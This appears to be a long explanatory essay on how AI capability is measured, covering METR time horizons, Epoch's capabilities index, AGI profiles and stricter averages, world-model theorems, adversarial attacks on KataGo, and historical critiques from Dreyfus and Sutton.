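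In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says some capabilities were still growing exponentially but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Neither result has an obvious place on a scale of hours. A person might need a week to design a good evaluation, but the models' problem was apparently the quality of their ideas, and nothing suggests they would have succeeded half the time at designing a smaller one.

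Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with the scale. METR had assumed that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They instead estimated the curve from METR's results for 26 models and found it almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 20 minutes is barely harder for a model than one that takes 3. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's graph. Nobody knows whether the curve flattens or steepens beyond the longest tasks, which take about 30 hours.

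### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Statistical indices drop human time and estimate how able each model is and how hard each test is from the scores alone. The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. The best-known index for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index of the research organisation Epoch AI, which Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

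score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. When *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50%.

For example, suppose three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have each taken one or both of two tests, and a is 1 for both tests. Ash scores 50% in mathematics and 12% in coding. The starting point of the scale is arbitrary, so we can set the difficulty of the mathematics test to 0. Ash's capability is then also 0, because it scored 50% on that test, and its 12% in coding means that the coding test has a difficulty of about 2. Birch took only the mathematics test and scored 73%, so its capability is 1. Cedar took only the coding test and also scored 73%, so its capability is 3.

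Birch and Cedar have the same score but took different tests. Ash's results link the tests and show that Cedar is well ahead. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 27% for Birch in coding and about 95% for Cedar in mathematics. Real scores never fit this neatly, so a program searches for the values that bring all the predictions as close as possible to the actual scores.

The index can combine benchmarks that share no unit, and it can still track progress after any one of them saturates because it also includes harder ones. However, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the result is harder to interpret. A programmer can make sense of a horizon of two hours, but would need other models' values to interpret an index value of 150.

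When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from METR's tasks and rescaled the results, their graph was almost identical to METR's graph of time horizons. METR's published horizons may therefore track ability on its software tasks quite well, even where the conversion into minutes is wrong.

METR used Epoch's index to judge whether AI was speeding up AI research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

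"Twice the pace" also assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Degrees Celsius have this property, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability does. Suppose a developer's models reach capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in successive years, which looks like steady progress. If we replaced every C and D with e^C and e^D and adjusted the formula to match, the predicted scores would stay the same, but the capabilities would become 2.7, 7.4 and 20, which looks like rapid acceleration.

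Epoch's scale is only partly arbitrary. When a is 1, each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on any test. But these are odds of success on test questions, and the same change in odds can matter far more in one job than in another. The index is good evidence that one model is ahead of another and fair evidence that Anthropic's models began gaining points faster, but it is much weaker evidence of how much more the models can do.

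### Profiles of human abilities

A single index also hides what a model is bad at. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests ten areas separately. The areas come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Most modern IQ tests are based on this theory. Each area is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum total of 100. The table converts the published points into a percentage for each area.

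| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
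| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zeros for long-term memory mean neither model could retain anything from one session to the next. One sample question is about the plot of a film the tester showed the model the previous weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers cover up this weakness by giving models very long inputs, so that a model can reread everything it needs. They think this is expensive and fails for work that builds on weeks of experience.

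The framework leaves out physical skills, so a robot that failed to fold towels would not score lower for it. It specifies kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder to train for but leaves more to the grader's judgement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the 2026 paper on competing definitions, adds that although the list of areas comes from an established theory, the weights and the rule for combining the areas are still a matter of choice.

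### Arithmetic and stricter averages

The total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that cannot retain any new information could count as generally intelligent, however well it did elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues share the concern, warning that a model with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

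Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter average. It belongs to a family of means with an adjustable exponent, p:

M_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n areas. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower p is, the more a weak area pulls down the result.

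Take a model that scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 in four areas:

- arithmetic mean: (90 + 90 + 90 + 10) / 4 = 70
- geometric mean: (90 × 90 × 90 × 10)^(1/4) ≈ 52
- harmonic mean: 4 / (1/90 + 1/90 + 1/90 + 1/10) = 30

A model with 70 in every area would get 70 on all three. If the uneven model improved its weakest score from 10 to 20, the arithmetic mean would rise by 2.5 points, but the harmonic mean by 18.

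Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (the total in an earlier version of the scores) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. Fourati supports the lower figures by noting that GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because a benchmark's scores depend on how hard its designers made it. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, the earlier model o3 had already scored 87.5%.

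Zeros are also a problem for the stricter averages. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing its one zero, for memory, with 1% instead would give about 39%, and with one billionth about 8%. Choosing one billionth over one millionth therefore halves the result, even though no test can distinguish between memory scores that small.

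A deaf person with perfect scores in every other area would average 90% with the arithmetic mean and zero with the geometric mean. Nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. A stricter average makes sense only for areas that the others depend on, such as memory, which is needed for learning over weeks, and neither formula identifies those areas.

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework avoids the problem by not calculating a total. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of these. A system's score in each of the ten is the percentage of a human sample that it outperforms. A system below the human median in any of them would probably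 struggle with some ordinary tasks.

Unlike raw test scores, percentiles give every faculty the same unit. But they stop being informative once a system outperforms everyone in the sample, as models probably would on factual knowledge. The framework is also still a plan. The paper profiles only imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are largely missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

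### Is there one underlying ability?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single number such as Epoch's C can summarise many scores. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue against calling such a number the model's intelligence, because benchmark success need not reflect any single trait inside the model. They compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and found that models with higher ARC-AGI scores often did not have higher LMArena ratings. They prefer to measure generality directly, as average performance across a wide range of tasks, and make no claim about what produces it.

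A common factor can arise without a common trait. Schools with larger budgets may get better results in mathematics, music and sport, though no single ability produces all three. Computing power may play the same role for AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which a wide range of capabilities rose with the amount of computation used in training. A larger training run usually includes more examples from every subject, so a model could improve at law and at chemistry for separate reasons.

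The usual reply is that the factor can be useful without being a trait, as long as it predicts scores on tests a model has not taken. Nguyen and Fithian found some support for this. They repeatedly set aside a fifth of METR's task families, estimated the models' abilities from the rest, and predicted the results on the missing fifth. Ability and human time together predicted success well. However, all the tasks involved software, so this does not show that the same number would predict how well a model drives or grades an argument. Dhar and colleagues' preferred measure has a similar weakness, because an average over many tasks depends on who chose the tasks.

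Predicting a score on a new test also requires knowing how hard the test is, and the index can estimate that only after some models have taken it. Until then, it can at most predict how models will rank. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led on the ARC-AGI-3 games with 99.9%, and its 44% narrowly led Espinola and colleagues' comparison of models controlling a robot arm. A common factor would predict that the same model ranks near the top of both lists, but not that its scores would be so far apart.

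## How mastery of a bounded task differs from reasoning about the world

A designer can fix some parts of a task and leave others open. For example, an engineer chooses a car's cameras but not what appears in front of them. The table compares the seven kinds of task on five points that affect how much we can infer from a high score.

| Task | Who chooses the inputs? | Do the rules stay fixed? | Does anything signal success? | Is failure free? | Does training cover what the system meets in use? |
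|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Speakers | Largely | A reference transcript in tests, nothing in use | In tests, but a wrong word in a police interview can do harm | Well for read English, less well for some accents, hardly at all for many languages |
| Language understanding | Anyone who types | No, meaning depends on context | Yes in exams, rarely in conversation | In tests, but bad advice can be costly | Very widely, though nobody knows exactly how far |
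| Balancing a pole | The designer, who supplies four exact numbers | Yes | An immediate signal of failure | Yes, in simulation | Almost completely, if the pole starts near upright |
| Drone racing and table tennis | The designer picks the sensors, opponents pick their moves | Yes | Yes, at every gate or point | Only in simulation | Closely for a known track or table, less for odd lighting or new tactics |
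| Driving | Everyone else on the road | Mostly, apart from roadworks and police directions | No, a safe trip may have been lucky | No | Well for common situations, never completely for rare ones |
| Household chores | Whoever lives there | No, homes differ | Only if someone checks | Often, but not near glass or a child | The chore, but not the home |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | The game's designers | Yes, but the player has to discover them | Yes, when a level ends | Nearly, since wasted moves only lower the score | Disputed, since developers may have used similar games |

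In all seven cases, people decided in advance how to measure success. Even for language models, which accept questions on any subject, most published scores came from questions that someone had written and could grade.

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) say such tests measure competence in "closed worlds", and argue that human intelligence shows most clearly when goals conflict, information is missing and nobody has prepared for the problem. The table splits this contrast into parts, which do not always occur together. For example, ARC-AGI-3 games have unfamiliar rules but are closed in almost every other way, while driving has familiar rules but its outcome depends on other people, and mistakes can be fatal.

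Unlimited practice with quick feedback helps explain where machines overtook human experts at controlling movement. The racing drones and Ace, the table tennis robot, could fail in a simulator as often as they needed to. A household robot would break too many real glasses if it learned this way, so its developers have relied mainly on recordings of people.

When training covers nearly everything a system will meet, the system can succeed by treating each situation like a similar one from training. Otherwise, it needs knowledge that applies to situations it has never practised. One common proposal is that it needs a world model, so that it can predict what an action would do before trying it.

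### What an agent with many goals must contain

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an intelligent machine does not need an internal model of the world, because it can react to what it senses and use the world itself as the model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a machine must have such a model if it reliably achieves enough different multi-step goals. Its choices must contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works.

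Researchers use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) stresses that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Richens and colleagues use a narrow definition. For them, a world model is a set of estimates of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Their proof makes these assumptions:

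- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The probabilities never change.
- The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.
- The agent has at least two actions and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- The agent accepts any goal that consists of up to n sub-goals in order, or of a choice between several such sequences. Its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

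With δ = 0.1, for example, the agent must succeed at least 45% of the time at a goal that a perfect agent would achieve 50% of the time.

An observer who sets the agent goals and watches its choices can then estimate each probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for goals with 11 sub-goals, 0.07 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. An agent that can handle long goals must therefore contain an accurate model, even if it often fails. With δ = 0.9, the agent's chance of success may be only a tenth of the best possible, but the error for goals with 1,001 sub-goals would still be at most about 0.06.

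### A drawer with two states

Suppose an agent controls a sticky drawer that is either open or closed. Pulling a closed drawer always opens it. Pushing an open drawer closes it 70% of the time and otherwise leaves it open. Pushing a closed drawer or pulling an open one does nothing.

An agent's immediate goal might be to have an open drawer closed after its next action. Pushing is the best choice whether it works 70% of the time or 7%, so the choice shows at most that pushing is better than pulling. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so an agent can be perfect at immediate goals without its choices revealing how likely its actions are to work.

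A longer goal can include a bet. The drawer starts closed, and the agent will have to push the open drawer ten times, pulling it open again after every success. Its first action places the bet. A pull means that it bets on the drawer closing at most r times in the ten pushes. A push, which does nothing to a closed drawer, means that it bets on more than r times. The observer offers this goal with different values of r:

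- When r is 6, the chance of at most 6 successes is 35% and the chance of more than 6 is 65%, so the best first action is a push.
- When r is 7, the chance of at most 7 successes is 62% and the chance of more than 7 is 38%, so the best first action is a pull.

The observer can conclude from the switch between 6 and 7 that a push works between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the range narrows to between 69.4% and 70.4%. The agent never states a probability, but it could not place the right bet every time without equivalent information. The general bound is looser because the two bets are almost equally good near the switching point, so an imperfect agent may switch too early or too late.

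Richens and colleagues also tried the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents did well on average but failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem's conclusion may therefore hold for less reliable agents than the proof requires. However, results from such a small environment are weak evidence about agents in homes or on roads.

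### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain information about its environment, but Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the agent uses this information to plan.

The theorem also assumes a great deal. As the drawer example shows, the goals in the proof are close to quiz questions about odds, so assuming that an agent handles all of them well is not far from assuming that it knows the odds. The result is still useful because it assumes nothing about how the agent works inside, so it applies equally to a neural network and a hand-written program.

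In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes choose at random, as long as δ is below one half, and to agents that cannot observe the full state of their environment. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that do not choose at random.

Without full observation, an agent to which every state looks the same can still satisfy the theorem and count as having a world model. Its goals refer to the hidden states, so it can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, even a perfect agent would not need to know the underlying world.

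Rare events limit what the theorem implies about driving. For an event with a probability of one in 1,000, the bound for n = 101 and δ = 0.1 allows an error of almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard and contain no information about rare events such as a mattress falling off a lorry. The theorem also assumes that no mistake is permanent, which is not true of driving.

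The theorem covers new goals in a familiar environment, but Figure's household robot had to do familiar chores in homes it had not seen before. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge, because the agent has to know what causes what. Suppose a warning lamp in one kitchen is lit whenever the hotplate is hot. A robot can plan well there without knowing which causes the other. But in a kitchen with a broken lamp, a robot that thought the lamp heated the hotplate would assume the hotplate was cold even when it was hot.

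Even a perfect world model does not guarantee good judgement. Go programs have a perfect model of the board, because the rules determine exactly what each move does, but they can still be badly wrong about who is winning.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is the strongest freely available Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses these estimates to examine possible continuations. The network learned by playing against itself.

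Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against fixed copies of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The attacker is so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs beat it. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. Human players easily learn to avoid the trap.

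When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the attacker won 97% of 1,000 games. With ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. A Go expert on the research team learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically unbeatable.

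In December 2022 KataGo's developers began including positions with rings in its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In the first of the other two, KataGo and an attacker took turns improving for nine rounds. In the second, the researchers built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness. The table shows how new or retrained attackers did against each defence.

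| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on rings, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on rings, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on rings, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
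| Training on rings, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Training on a particular attack usually stopped that attack. The May 2023 version of KataGo won all 50 games in one test against the original attacker, but after further training, the attacker became effective again. The "gift" attack exploited a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then prevented it from recapturing.

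The defences made attacks less reliable and increased the computing power they required. The new attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round version won only 4% when that version examined 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computing power.

The attackers made only legal moves on an ordinary board, so fixed rules do not guarantee that training covers everything that can happen under them. Tseng and colleagues think training KataGo against itself is a likely cause of its weakness, because an opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to exploit it.

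Researchers cannot run the same test on people, because they cannot stop a human champion from learning while they play thousands of games in search of a flaw. But KataGo's inability to learn during a match is also a weakness, since a champion who lost one ring would watch for the next. KataGo's network judges most groups of stones extremely well, but it apparently has no general way of telling when a group is safe.

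### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for RAND, that success on restricted problems was poor evidence of progress towards general intelligence. He found the same pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" across the field. For example, researchers had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and many then expected good machine translation soon. Five US agencies spent about $16 million on translation research over the next decade, and Dreyfus called the result the field's clearest failure.

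In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 a chess program he wrote with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice.

Dreyfus thought the remaining problems were different in kind from the ones researchers had solved. People can keep things at the edge of their attention, distinguish what is essential from what is accidental, and tolerate ambiguity. He argued that digital computer programs could do none of these, and that further progress on many problems would need a completely different sort of machine, perhaps one more like the brain.

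Dreyfus later called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is like gaining height by climbing a hill and concluding that more climbing will lead to the sky.

The argument holds up well as a warning that the solved part of a problem may not be a fair sample of the whole. SHRDLU's skill with blocks did not lead to a program that could discuss trade. Navlab's trip across the United States gave its builders no good way to tell how hard the remaining 2% would be.

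Dreyfus's predictions about what machines could not do have held up less well. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, reports that Dreyfus did not think a computer-controlled arm could move fast enough to play ping-pong, though Papert was a hostile critic and may have simplified the argument. The robot Ace has since beaten professionals at table tennis. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Today's language models also run on digital computers, though their neural networks are closer to the alternative Dreyfus favoured than to the programs of 1965.

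The later argument by Dreyfus and Dreyfus has held up better. They suggested that common sense might consist largely of know-how, or knowing what to do in a vast number of particular cases. A child who plays with liquids for years may learn how they typically behave without forming a theory of them. Their view fits both the success of language models and household robots that learn from enormous numbers of examples and the failures of KataGo, which learned from millions of games, but not games of the right kind.

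At least one early step, predicting the next word, led towards more general systems. Large language models learn this way, as the trigram models in older speech recognisers did, but with far more text and context. Yet anyone judging by demonstrations in the early 1970s would have thought SHRDLU much closer to understanding language than a trigram model. Dreyfus was right that early success was a bad guide to later progress, but wrong to infer that digital computers could not go much further.

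### General methods, scale and reward

Richard Sutton, who helped develop the 1983 pole-balancing learner, drew a more optimistic lesson from the same history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers repeatedly build their knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use ever more computing power, mainly search and learning, do much better in the long run. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

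David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, made a bolder proposal with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton in *Reward is enough* (2021). They suggested that an agent learning to maximise reward in a rich enough environment will develop the abilities people associate with intelligence, because it needs them to earn the reward. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to recognise dirty utensils, remember where things belong and encourage children to make less mess. They also suggested that a powerful enough learner of this kind could become generally intelligent.

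The history of speech and language systems mostly supports Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. Neural networks replaced pronouncing dictionaries and hand-written grammars, then general-purpose models replaced many separate language systems. The 1970s support it less clearly than Sutton suggests. He counts that decade's speech programme as a victory for statistical methods, but Harpy, the system that met the programme's target, depended on a small grammar that its builders had compiled in advance.

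Robots still rely on much human engineering. GPT-6 Astra did much worse with a robot arm when it had no standard software to calculate the joint angles. Swift's developers had to correct their simulator with measurements from real flights. Sutton's argument is consistent with such help being useful in the short run, so these cases would count against it only if robots still needed the help as computing power grew.

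KataGo is a harder case. Its success came from search and learning, the methods Sutton recommends, and its reward for winning was exactly right. Yet when KataGo examined about 2,400 times as many positions per move, the ring attacker's success rate fell only from 97% to 72%. A defender of *Reward is enough* could reply that KataGo's environment was too poor because it contained no opponents that exploited rings. This is plausible, but the hypothesis is hard to test if its defenders can blame the environment or the learning method whenever an agent falls short.

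Language models are also better evidence for *The Bitter Lesson* than for *Reward is enough*, because they are trained mostly to predict text. Sutton does not regard them as a clear success for either idea, and said in a 2025 interview that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. Given the ARC-AGI-3 results, this distinction seems overstated for the models of 2026. Astra could predict the effects of its moves well enough to finish most levels in fewer actions than people, though it had also been trained with rewards.

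### One gap or several

Fletcher and Khan reject an assumption that both positions share, that general intelligence is a single goal that a method either can or cannot reach. They point out that researchers and companies disagree about what AGI means, and that human intelligence varies from person to person and from one ability to another. They draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory that people have eight or more separate intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones. On this view, there is no single human level for AI to reach, so the distance between narrow AI and general intelligence can't be described as a single gap.

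Fletcher and Khan treat matching humans at coding or translation as evidence of specialised competence. They note that for at least a decade Google's search engine has recalled more facts than any person can, but that nobody calls it an AGI. They would rather ask which combinations of models, tools and institutions could produce general intelligence than which model is the cleverest.

The seven cases fit this view in an important respect, because their remaining gaps have different causes. Household robots need to handle unfamiliar objects, and more video of people seems to help. Driverless cars need to handle rare hazards, so extra miles on ordinary roads help little. KataGo needs to resist opponents that search for its mistakes. Progress on one of these problems need not help with the others.

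The view explains less well what the gaps have in common. Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. People's scores on different mental tests are also correlated, which counts against Gardner's claim that the intelligences are separate. Some abilities also matter in many areas. A system that could quickly learn any unfamiliar task, as Chollet's definition requires, could use that ability to close most of the other gaps.

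It seems best to measure the gaps separately, without assuming that each will need its own solution. A forecast with a single date for human-level AI combines abilities that may arrive years apart.

### Moving the goalposts

Any argument that a machine's success falls short of intelligence faces the objection that, if every solved task stops counting, no machine could ever provide evidence of intelligence. The historian Pamela McCorduck observed in *Machines Who Think* that once a machine can do something, people stop treating it as a sign of intelligence, a pattern researchers call the AI effect. A popular version, attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, critics dismissed the result as brute force.

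The objection is a good one against people who change their standard only because a machine has met it. When they call speech recognition "just computation", they point to no mistake the recogniser makes, only to the fact that engineers know how it works. Nobody would call people unintelligent because a neuroscientist had explained how they recognise words.

A machine can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. A Go program that could beat every human champion seemed certain to recognize when its stones were in danger, until the ring attack showed that it could fail to do so. BERT did well on an ordinary inference test but could not reliably tell whether one sentence followed from another. Because these failures involve the abilities being tested, they are good reasons to revise the tests, whether or not anyone also wants to preserve a special place for humans.

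A fair revision should therefore name a specific failure and apply the same standard to people. Critics are more convincing when they state a test's limits before a machine passes it, as the ARC Prize Foundation did when it launched ARC-AGI-3. The scientists behind the Winograd Schema Challenge were more open to the charge of moving the goalposts because, after machines had passed, they played down what that success meant.

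Companies can also define AGI in ways that make it easier to claim. Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied achieving AGI to $100 billion in profits, at a time when declaring AGI would have limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. A company could earn that much from a very popular narrow product, while a generally intelligent system would not qualify if nobody paid for it.
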